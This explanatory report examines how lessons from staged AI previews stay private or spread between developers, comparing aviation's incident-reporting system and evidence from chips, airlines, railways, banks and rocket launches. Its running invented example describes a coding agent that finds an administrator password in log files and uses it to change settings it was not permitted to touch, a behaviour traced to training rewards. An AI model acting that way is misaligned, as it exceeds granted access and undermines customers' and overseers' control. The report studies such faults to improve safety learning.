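# Private lessons from staged AI rollouts and shared safety learning across an industry

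## Staged rollouts and where their lessons go

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to a few users, or in a weaker form, before its wide release, so that problems appear while exposure is small. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often begin with a limited preview, in which only selected customers, testers or partners may use a model. The developer watches what goes wrong, makes changes and then widens access. In commercial aviation, investigators publish their findings about an accident, and regulators can turn those findings into requirements for every manufacturer. An AI developer, by contrast, can often repair a fault found in a preview without any competitor learning about it.

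### An invented failure

Suppose company A builds a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by running commands on a computer, and lets twenty customers use it in a limited preview. One customer asks the agent to speed up a nightly data job. The agent has no permission to change the job's settings, but while reading log files it finds an administrator's password left there by mistake and uses it to change the settings anyway. The job runs faster and nothing breaks, but an engineer notices the administrator login the next morning and complains.

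Company A's staff review the session records and trace the behaviour to training. Some of the practice tasks had passwords left in files, and the agent was rewarded for finishing those tasks by any means that worked. The company removes the tasks, retrains the agent, and adds a filter that stops it from using any password the customer did not provide for the job. It also writes a test that plants a password in a log file and records what the agent does. The agent passes, and company A releases it to everyone. From company A's point of view, the preview succeeded, because the fault disrupted one customer's morning and was fixed before the agent reached thousands of others.

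Company B is preparing a preview of its own agent, which it trained on similar practice tasks. If company B receives an account of the fault that includes the trigger and the test, its engineers can plant a password in a log file that afternoon and find out whether their agent has the same problem. Without that account, whether they find the fault during the preview depends largely on their customers. If one of those customers has a password in a log file, company B may learn of the fault only through another incident. But if all of them keep passwords in a vault, the preview turns up nothing and company B widens access. The fault then first appears among the general public, where an agent with an administrator's password might delete the data instead of speeding up the job.

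### How the meaning of "staged release" changed

Software engineers were using staged rollouts before AI developers adopted them. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running online services, describes the usual method. The operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary), compares it with the rest (the control), and then decides whether to continue or roll back. This limits the effect of defects; if one makes 20% of requests fail but only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, the overall error rate is 1%. The chapter also warns that the sample must be large enough, and the trial long enough, to represent the full service, since some defects typically appear only under heavy load. Company B's careful customers are likewise an unrepresentative sample. The result of a canary trial is meant only for the operator, who uses it to decide whether to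 proceed.

In AI, "staged release" first meant releasing larger and larger versions of a model, rather than gradually letting more people use it. In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2, the numerical values that make up a trained model, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Anyone could download each version as it came out. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals left time to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller versions would guide decisions about the larger ones.

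Later writers used "staged release" to describe who could use a system at each stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treated it as early access for chosen organisations and recommended independent audits during that period. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed gradual release on a scale from fully closed to fully open systems and gave an example that combined both senses of the phrase. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked twelve days later.

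By 2024 the two senses were distinct enough for *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) to list them as separate safety measures. One is to offer a model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers, and to release the weights only after a period of observation. The other is to keep the model on those servers throughout and widen access from a few selected businesses to a larger public. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, groups both measures with limiting use to vetted users, under the heading "staging the access to the model".

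The forum post *Staged release* complains that the term has become vague. Its author writes that, for a model that only its developer hosts, the term can mean starting with a weaker version, with few users, or with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer). The author also doubts that staging adds much for a developer who already tests thoroughly before release and monitors use well, but had the impression that no laboratory yet did all of that very well. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), one interviewee still describes staging in the older sense, as a sequence that starts with research papers, goes on to an API and ends with the weights.

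This shift changed who can learn about a model's faults. Once the weights are public, any researcher can run the model, look for faults and publish what they find, and the developer cannot recall it. When the developer hosts the model instead, outsiders cannot run it themselves and the developer can withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea behind hosting, known as structured access, as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. This control makes a fault much easier to repair, because the developer can change every copy in use at once. However, the fullest record of what went wrong stays on the developer's own servers, while outsiders see only the answers to their own requests. Solaiman noted in 2023 that hosted access limits research by outsiders.

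Outsiders can learn even less from a limited preview, because few of them can try the model. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with officials. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, citing Bloomberg News, reported that there were 20 partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wanted to see whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do ordinary work.

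### Incidents, near misses and lessons

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it. Company A's agent changed the settings without permission, so the event was an incident even though the customer lost nothing. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the agent had drafted a command containing the password and the customer's approval step had blocked it, that would have been a near miss. Both result from an underlying flaw, in this case the agent's trained readiness to use any password it finds. A flaw can exist in a system for months before circumstances cause it to produce an incident or a near miss.

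Sources define these terms differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near misses as a kind of incident, separate from flaws, which are conditions of the system rather than events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an event without harm qualifies. The public AI Incident Database accepts a "near harm event". The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which must have led to a result such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The invented password case might earn an entry in the database, but it would fall outside the Act's definition. This difference matters for learning because it is better to study a fault before it has hurt anyone.

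A private lesson is knowledge of a failure, its cause or its remedy that stays within the company that found it. Shared learning happens when one company's lesson reaches others in time, and in enough detail, for them to act on it. A press report that an agent had misused a password would give company B's engineers little idea what to test, and a full technical account would come too late if it arrived a year after they had opened their agent to the public. Wei and Heim call the corresponding aim of a reporting system "safety learning" and distinguish it from accountability, which means holding somebody responsible for harm already done.

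The last of these terms, the learning curve, comes from the study of manufacturing. It is the fall in failures, or in cost, per unit of use as experience accumulates. Company A's curve might plot unauthorised uses of a password per million tasks against the number of tasks the agent has carried out. A learning curve can follow the experience of one company or of a whole industry. The two differ by the amount of spillover, which is the part of one company's experience that improves another company's results.

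### What a rollout can yield

The preview led company A to repair its agent by retraining it and adding a filter. The repair protects people who use that model, but company B cannot install it, because the retraining changed company A's weights and the filter fits company A's software. The repair also may not last, since a successor trained from scratch can have the same fault.

Company A also improved its process in ways that outlast the model. It now runs the planted-password test on every new version, and whoever assembles practice tasks knows to look for stray passwords. OpenAI described both kinds of gain when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview. It said its staff reproduce and fix newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), then add them to the company's standing set of tests. The announcement does not mention sharing these jailbreaks with other developers.

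Knowledge that other companies can use has to be written up separately. In the password case, this would be a short account of the trigger, the probable cause in training and the design of the test, written so that an engineer with a different model could apply it. A company can finish its repair and improve its process without writing such an account. Writing it takes the time of the people preparing the wide release. It also requires removing customers' details and deciding how much to disclose about training methods, and most of the benefit goes to competitors. But it is the only one of the three results that can help the field, because a repair and an internal process do nothing for a company that has not heard of them.

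### How a lesson leaves the company

A lesson from a preview can reach a competitor by six routes:

- Publication: company A describes the fault in a paper, a blog post or the safety document that accompanies the model, where anyone can read it.
- Confidential exchange: company A tells other developers under an agreement that keeps the account from everyone else.
- Report to a government: company A notifies an authority, which may or may not pass the substance on to other companies.
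- Shared contractors and evaluators: a testing firm that works for both companies sees the fault at one and thinks to look for it at the other, as far as its contracts allow.
- Staff who move: an engineer who worked on the diagnosis takes a job at company B and brings the experience along.
- Outsiders who find the same fault: a customer, an independent researcher or a rival comes upon it in company A's product and makes it known.

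Company A normally decides whether to publish a lesson or share it confidentially, though a law can compel a report to a government. Contractors, former staff and outsiders may pass on a lesson without company A's agreement, but which lessons they pass on is a matter of chance, and an outsider who sees the agent misbehave will seldom be able to tell which practice tasks caused it. Testers inside a preview are better placed to report a fault but risk more by doing so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised the worry that auditors with early access might fear losing it if they shared unflattering results.

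Concern about closed channels dates back to the first staged rollouts. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues wrote that private results hinder coordination between laboratories, and reported that OpenAI had largely been unable to learn how far others had got in replicating GPT-2. They encouraged laboratories to experiment with ways of communicating with one another.

### The question in two parts

If each company learns only from its own staged rollouts, can the industry reduce failures as much as it would by pooling experience? And how many times will companies repeat one another's failures in the process?

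The answers can differ. Suppose that five developers' agents have the password fault and that each developer finds it in its own preview. All five fix it, and failure rates a year later might look the same as if the first company had told the rest. But the failure has happened five times instead of once. That may be acceptable for the sake of letting companies keep their methods private if each failure only ruins someone's morning. It would be harder to accept if each one deleted a database, and some of the harms that worry frontier developers are much worse than that.

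A fault that appears once in a very large number of tasks may never show up in any single company's preview, even though five companies' previews combined would have revealed it. Pooling results helps less when a fault is peculiar to company A's training, because company B then has nothing to look for in its own system. How much the companies lose by learning separately therefore depends on how similar their systems are and how often the same causes produce the same failures in more than one of them.

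## Aviation: from one accident to rules for every manufacturer

Airliners from rival manufacturers burn the same fuel, use the same airports and contain many of the same parts, so a fault that brings down one model can often bring down another. Since the 1940s, governments have developed a procedure for turning lessons from crashes into requirements. Companies have no legal duty to act until a regulator intervenes, and the whole process can take more than a decade.

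### What binds whom

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for its member states, and Annex 13 to its founding convention covers accident investigations. The state where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation, and the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The investigation's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) notes that the investigating state must publish its final report, within twelve months if possible. These duties all fall on governments, and Annex 13 does not oblige manufacturers to change their aircraft.

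In the United States, Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, with establishing the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident, according to its chairwoman's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The NTSB needs to be independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, because the FAA may have contributed to the accident. The NTSB can make recommendations to the FAA, an airline, a manufacturer or the Army, but it cannot force them to comply. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to a recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports that the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable after a 2025 collision over Washington.

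The FAA's quickest way to compel changes is an airworthiness directive. It issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition probably exists in others of the same design. A directive is legally binding, but it covers only the product it names, such as one model of aircraft or engine, and only that product's operators must comply. If a directive orders airlines to replace a valve on the Boeing 747, it doesn't require Airbus to check its own valves. Regulators abroad usually adopt the directive for 747s registered in their countries, so lessons issued this way spread more easily between countries than between manufacturers.

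To reach every manufacturer, the FAA has to change its general regulations. It publishes a proposal, takes comments, weighs costs against benefits and issues a final rule. A change to the certification standards normally applies only to designs submitted afterwards. To cover aircraft already flying, the FAA must impose separate requirements on the companies that hold the design approvals and the airlines that operate the aircraft.

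### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that vapour in the nearly empty centre fuel tank had ignited. It could not establish the ignition source with certainty, but thought the most likely one was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring. Other airliners also had wiring in their tanks, and many, like the 747, had air-conditioning units beneath the centre tank that warmed the fuel and made the vapour easier to ignite.

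| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | NTSB recommends reducing explosive vapour in fuel tanks | 5 months |
| August 2000 | NTSB adopts its final report | 4 years |
| May 2001 | FAA orders design reviews for large airliners | nearly 5 years |
| November 2005 | FAA proposes limits on flammable vapour | 9 years |
| July 2008 | FAA issues the final rule on vapour | 12 years |
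| 2017 | Nine-year period for retrofits ends | 21 years |

The first general rule dealt with ignition. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) included a special regulation, SFAR 88, which required companies that held the approval for a large turbine-powered airliner, or for a later modification to one, to show that the design of its fuel tank system ruled out sources of ignition. Boeing's rivals therefore had to search their own aircraft for a class of fault that had destroyed one of Boeing's, much as company B would search its coding agent for company A's password fault. When the reviews found unsafe conditions, the FAA issued airworthiness directives for the affected models. Airlines then had to revise their maintenance programmes, and the FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004)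 moved their deadline from December 2004 to December 2008.

The NTSB had argued from the start that nobody could be sure of finding every source of ignition, so the fuel vapour had to be made less flammable. One way to do this is inerting, or feeding nitrogen into the tank to displace oxygen. In 2001 an industry working group advised the FAA that the available inerting systems cost too much for their benefit. FAA engineers responded with a simpler design. In March 2001, nearly five years after TWA 800, the centre tank of a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok and killed a flight attendant.

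The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) placed duties on both manufacturers and operators but let them choose the technology. The manufacturer's duties fall on whoever holds the US type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, which both Airbus and Boeing need to sell to American airlines. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reported that airlines had nine years to retrofit 2,730 Airbus and Boeing passenger aircraft built since 1991. The final rule left out some large aircraft in private and corporate use that the 2005 proposal would have covered, according to AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2008).

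Any manufacturer could read the NTSB's first recommendations within five months of the TWA 800 accident and act on them. The FAA took twelve years to make the whole industry address the vapour problem, through a rule that got nitrogen into the tanks. The dispute over cost suggests that few companies would have acted without it.

### Learning before the crash

Investigators can only study what has already gone wrong. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. United's warning was a private lesson, and the industry then had no regular way to pass it to TWA.

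The FAA responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it therefore founded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send their reports to NASA. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how these reports are handled. Experts screen each one and alert the people concerned if a hazard is critical. Analysts then combine accounts of the same event and remove anything that would identify the people involved. The de-identified report goes into a public database that dates back to 1988. NASA also issues bulletins and newsletters and holds monthly calls with the industry.

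Reporters get a safe harbour, a limited legal promise that reports made in good faith will not be used to punish them. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in an enforcement case unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The waiver gives a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude a personal reason to file promptly.

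ASRS depends on what people notice and choose to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), adds data that airlines would otherwise keep private, including aircraft recordings and crew reports. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, removes identities and combines the data, and each airline can compare itself with the rest. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that this kind of cooperation required legal protection, because organisations needed to be confident that sharing would not lead to enforcement.

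### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk was nearly forty times lower in the last period than in the first.

More recent US figures also show a decline, though they measure something different. Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* gives about 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2010. These figures cover all civil flying, and small private aircraft account for most of the accidents. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without authorisation, fell from 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023 to 26 in 2026.

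Shared learning accounts for some of this improvement, but nobody can say how much. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, airlines moved much of their training into simulators, and aircraft gained instruments that warn of high ground and nearby traffic. No large airline industry flew the same aircraft while keeping its accident findings secret, so there is no comparison group. The causes also overlap, because findings from earlier crashes are part of the reason airliners carry those warning instruments. The FAA required ground-proximity warning systems after the 1974 crash near Dulles, and Congress required collision-avoidance equipment after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

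### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes less than five months apart show how aviation's safety system can circulate a warning that omits the most important information. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail, but did not mention that step in the maintenance log. The next day, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft with a different crew, and it crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

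Boeing quickly warned airlines in a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA followed a day later with an emergency airworthiness directive. Both documents explained how pilots could recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and switch off the motor causing it, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described that software to airlines on 10 November. By the end of the month, Indonesia's investigators had published a preliminary report with the flight data.

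In early December the FAA estimated that the fault, if not corrected, could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency kept that estimate to itself and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Airlines and pilots had the emergency procedure but did not know how dangerous the regulator thought the aircraft was. Boeing's engineers had discovered in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but the company also withheld this from the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

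On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the trim motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. It crashed, and 157 people died. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring every manufacturer to disclose safety-critical systems of this kind to the FAA during certification.

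### Washington, January 2025

The 737 MAX warnings lacked important facts, whereas the FAA already had most of the facts it needed before the Washington collision. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was on a charted route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing jet. The NTSB named the FAA's placement of that route as part of the probable cause, along with the agency's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations. The board also criticised the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and found that the helicopter was flying above its permitted altitude.

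Several reporting systems had recorded signs of the danger. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. The public ASRS database held 33 such reports going back to 1988. In one from April 2024, a pilot described a helicopter about 300 feet below him on the approach, said controllers had given no warning, and suggested better separation. Radar recorded 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

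The FAA's software for finding risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport in three years. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for rule violations and did not classify any as a near midair collision. Controllers in the airport's tower had understood the risk much earlier. After a near miss in 2013 in almost the same place, they formed a working group with helicopter operators and proposed moving or abolishing the route, without success. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its chart specifications reserved the word "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

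Other organisations could also have acted, but they lacked some of the information. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not routinely use the FAA's public data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. PSA belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the radar data on close encounters. Because of the confidentiality that persuades airlines to contribute, even the NTSB's investigators received only high-level summaries of the pilots' reports to their airlines. The frequency of the close calls became public only in March 2025, according to ABC News' *Close calls at Washington DC airport raise questions*.

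Some of the danger is easier to see in hindsight. Airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. An analyst using that ranking would have looked at other airports first. The measure was misleading because the equipment suppresses such commands below 900 feet, where the collision happened. But controllers had identified the dangerous location without national statistics, so the FAA can hardly claim that the danger was undetectable.

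FAA administrator Bryan Bedford conceded to senators in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* that the agency had the data but failed "to translate that data into action". That is a fair description of the FAA, though it fits the Army and PSA less well. A National Academies committee that examined the case for Congress reached a similar conclusion in *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* (November 2026). It found that the FAA did not consistently use the information it had to identify hazards. The committee also found that the agency often corrected breaches of procedure without asking what had allowed the hazard to develop.

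The FAA moved much faster after the crash. The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations on 11 March 2025, and within three days the FAA had removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts. A near miss nearly twelve years earlier had led controllers to question that section. A year after removing it, the FAA told controllers to stop relying on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airliners around busy airports.

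Other remedies have taken longer. The NTSB has long urged the FAA to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed on such a requirement for civil aircraft on 17 November 2026, but AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reported that they had not yet passed it or settled the terms for military aircraft. That same month, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), the National Academies committee reviewed four days of helicopter traffic at Reagan National and found that controllers had not assigned any altitudes. It had found the same omission in the recordings from the night of the collision.

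## Learning from others' failures: a worked model and the record of other industries

Aviation's safety record cannot show how much shared learning contributed to it, but a small model can show what that contribution depends on. Studies of chip makers, airlines, railways, banks and rocket launches give some idea of how much organisations learn from one another in practice.

### Four previews, separate or pooled

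The figures in this example are invented. Suppose four companies each preview a coding agent, and all four agents have the password fault. Each agent misuses a password once in every 1,000 tasks on average, because only some customers leave passwords where the agent can find them. Each preview runs for 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that the tasks are independent, that staff notice every misuse, and that one company's account of the fault is enough for the others to fix their agents.

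If the chance of a failure in one task is p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, a company that relies on its own preview has a 37% chance of widening access without having seen the fault. If the four companies pool their experience, n becomes 4,000 and the chance falls to 1.8%. A company working alone would need a preview four times as long to do as well.

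The chance that none of the four previews produces the failure is 1.8% whether or not the companies pool their findings. If they don't, there is only a 16% chance that all four find it, and an 82% chance that at least one company knows about the fault while at least one other releases its agent without knowing. On average, about one and a half of the four agents reach the public without their makers having found the fault.

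Silence also harms customers more. Each of the four companies has its own first failure, whereas only one does if it tells the others at once and they act before their own agents fail.

These results depend on generous assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

| Version of the example | Chance of missing the fault alone | Chance when four companies pool |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 37% | 1.8% |
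| Staff notice one misuse in five | 82% | 45% |
| Only half of failure types are common to all four | 37% | 19% on average |
| The failure occurs once in a million tasks | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| One company's customers never trigger it, but the others' do | 100% for that company | 5% for that company |

Pooling loses much of its value if staff overlook most failures, since a company cannot share what it has not noticed. It loses about half its value if half of the failure types are unique to one company's agent. The miss rate for those types stays at 37%, compared with 1.8% for the others, so the overall miss rate is about 19%.

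Previews of this size are too small to catch very rare failures. If an agent deletes a customer's database once in a million tasks, four pooled previews will almost certainly miss it, and the first case will occur after wide release. The companies would then need to share what they learn from public use as well as from their previews.

The last row of the table shows company B, whose customers are careful. For them p is zero, so (1 − 0)^n equals 1 however large n is. Company B could run its preview for ten million tasks and learn nothing about the fault, but one report from a company with careless customers would reveal it.

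### Partial sharing and late sharing

Spillover between companies is usually partial. Economists measure it with a parameter, θ (theta), the value of a unit of another company's experience relative to a unit of one's own. At θ = 0 companies learn nothing from each other, and at θ = 1 they learn as much from a rival's failure as from their own. If four companies have each run x tasks, each one's effective experience is x(1 + 3θ).

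Suppose each doubling of effective experience cuts the failure rate by 20%, and the rate with no spillover is normalized to 1.00. At θ = 1/3, effective experience doubles to 2x and the failure rate falls to 0.80. At θ = 1, effective experience doubles again to 4x and the rate falls to 0.64. Going a third of the way to complete sharing therefore yields more than half of the benefit.

When companies differ in size, the smaller one gains more from sharing. If a leader has run 100,000 tasks and a newcomer 1,000, again with θ = 1/3, sharing cuts the newcomer's failure rate by about two-thirds and the leader's by about a tenth of one per cent. The more experienced company therefore has little reason to join an exchange, unless it expects a rival's failure to damage its own business.

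Both calculations assume that lessons arrive immediately. If company A reports the password fault after company B has replaced its agent, the report helps only if the new agent has the same fault. If half of all faults survive each replacement and company B replaces its agent every six months, reports that take a year to arrive will apply to only a quarter of the faults they might have prevented. Aviation's fuel tank rule was still useful after a twelve-year wait because airlines fly the same aircraft for decades.

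### Chip makers

The best-known estimate of θ concerns production costs, not accidents. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied 32 companies that made memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Their data covered each company's quarterly shipments across seven generations of chip. Learning in this industry largely means making fewer defective chips. Early in the production of a new chip, as much as 90% of a factory's output can be defective, and experience can bring that below 10%.

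The economists did not have the companies' costs, so they worked them out from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition among a few large producers. They then found the value of θ that best fitted the fall in costs. On average, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience, and a chip made by another company counted about 0.3 times as much as one made in-house, whether or not the other company was in the same country.

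That 0.3 is less certain than the 20%. Irwin and Klenow's first method gave very imprecise spillover estimates, and the more precise ones relied on a simplifying assumption about costs that, if wrong, would make spillovers look too large. The estimate also varies with the assumed sensitivity of demand to price, from about 0.2 to about 0.4 across the range they tried. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later analysis of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once.

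Still, the chip makers learned from their rivals' experience even though they competed fiercely. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge travelled, but suggested joint ventures, engineers changing jobs and engineers trading favours. Because the rest of the industry usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, a typical company gained more of its effective experience from others' output than from its own. An AI industry without any formal exchange might likewise have a θ well above zero. But companies work hard to acquire a better way of making chips because it earns money every day, whereas they can more easily ignore a rival's rare failure.

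Chip makers' experience with one generation of chips seldom carried over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable effect in only two of the seven cases they tested. Seven companies successfully entered the market for one new generation without having made the previous one. If AI models resembled chips in this respect, a late lesson would be worth very little. But the comparison is loose, because a developer may train a new model on many of the same practice tasks and so reproduce the old fault.

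### Airlines

Published accident reports don't benefit every airline equally. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) examined 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes in the NTSB's reports into 23 categories and compared each airline's history with its later rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

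Airlines improved more after events with varied causes than after events with similar causes. A typical increase in the variety of causes across an airline's recent events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. One executive explained how this could happen. A pilot at his airline had taken off without de-icing, and a mechanic had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The two mistakes seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that both men had been hurrying to keep flights on time. After either event alone, the airline might have blamed the individual and missed the pressure to stay on schedule.

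Haunschild and Sullivan used the total distance flown by the industry to measure learning from others. As that total grew, accident and incident rates fell at airlines with many types of aircraft, but the researchers found no such improvement at airlines with one or few types. Those airlines had much higher rates to begin with, 7.4 events per 100,000 departures compared with 2.8. All of the airlines could read the same NTSB reports. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with many types were more likely to have staff whose job was to analyse the reports, or that regulators pressed them harder.

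That finding is weaker evidence of shared learning than it first appears. The industry's total distance flown, the quality of engines and the number of safety rules all rise every year, so a fall in accidents that follows total distance could come from any of them. The study shows more convincingly that airlines with access to the same information had different results.

Sometimes a company knows that another has found a problem and still does nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan cite the Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators found that in 1995 British Airways had recommended a change to the aircraft's water deflectors, which Air France had not made.

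### Railways, banks and rockets

American freight railways offer a more direct comparison between learning from a company's own accidents and learning from other companies'. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analyses the accident costs of the largest freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was close to its aspiration level, the rate it would regard as normal, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below that level, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. A company whose preview has gone as expected may therefore be the least inclined to study a competitor's incident.

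Eighteen years later, the same researchers studied the railways again. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) distinguished between a railway copying another's response to an accident and following the advice of an outside body that had investigated it. It found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but that they did so through investigators' recommendations and regulation. Recommendations also helped more than analyses. For company B, this suggests that a recommendation such as "plant a password in a log file and see what the agent does" would be more useful than a long account of what happened at company A.

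Ji-Yub Kim and Anne Miner's 2007 study of American commercial banks looked at survival instead of accidents. They tested whether a bank was more likely to stay in business after others had failed, or had come close to failing and recovered. They found evidence that banks learned from both. A bank may also last longer after a competitor closes because it picks up the competitor's customers. Near-failures are useful evidence of learning because the troubled bank recovers and goes on competing, so its rivals don't take over its market.

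Space agencies and launch companies seem to have been much worse at learning from near misses, at least from their own. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, and concluded that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they estimated that after a year organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

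The space shuttle shows what can happen when an organisation counts a near miss as a success. Madsen and Desai describe a launch of Atlantis in which a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission went ahead and NASA did little to investigate. On a later launch, insulation broke off again and led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven. The investigation into Columbia produced 29 recommended changes (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). NASA had access to all the facts about Atlantis but gave them too little attention, and an exchange with other launch organisations would not have changed that.

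### A fault in the statistics

Some of this evidence may exaggerate how much companies learn. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests a method common in such studies, which tries to predict the next failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. The paper applies the method to simulated histories of 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had gone before. Although there was nothing to learn, the method usually indicated that organisations had learned from failure.

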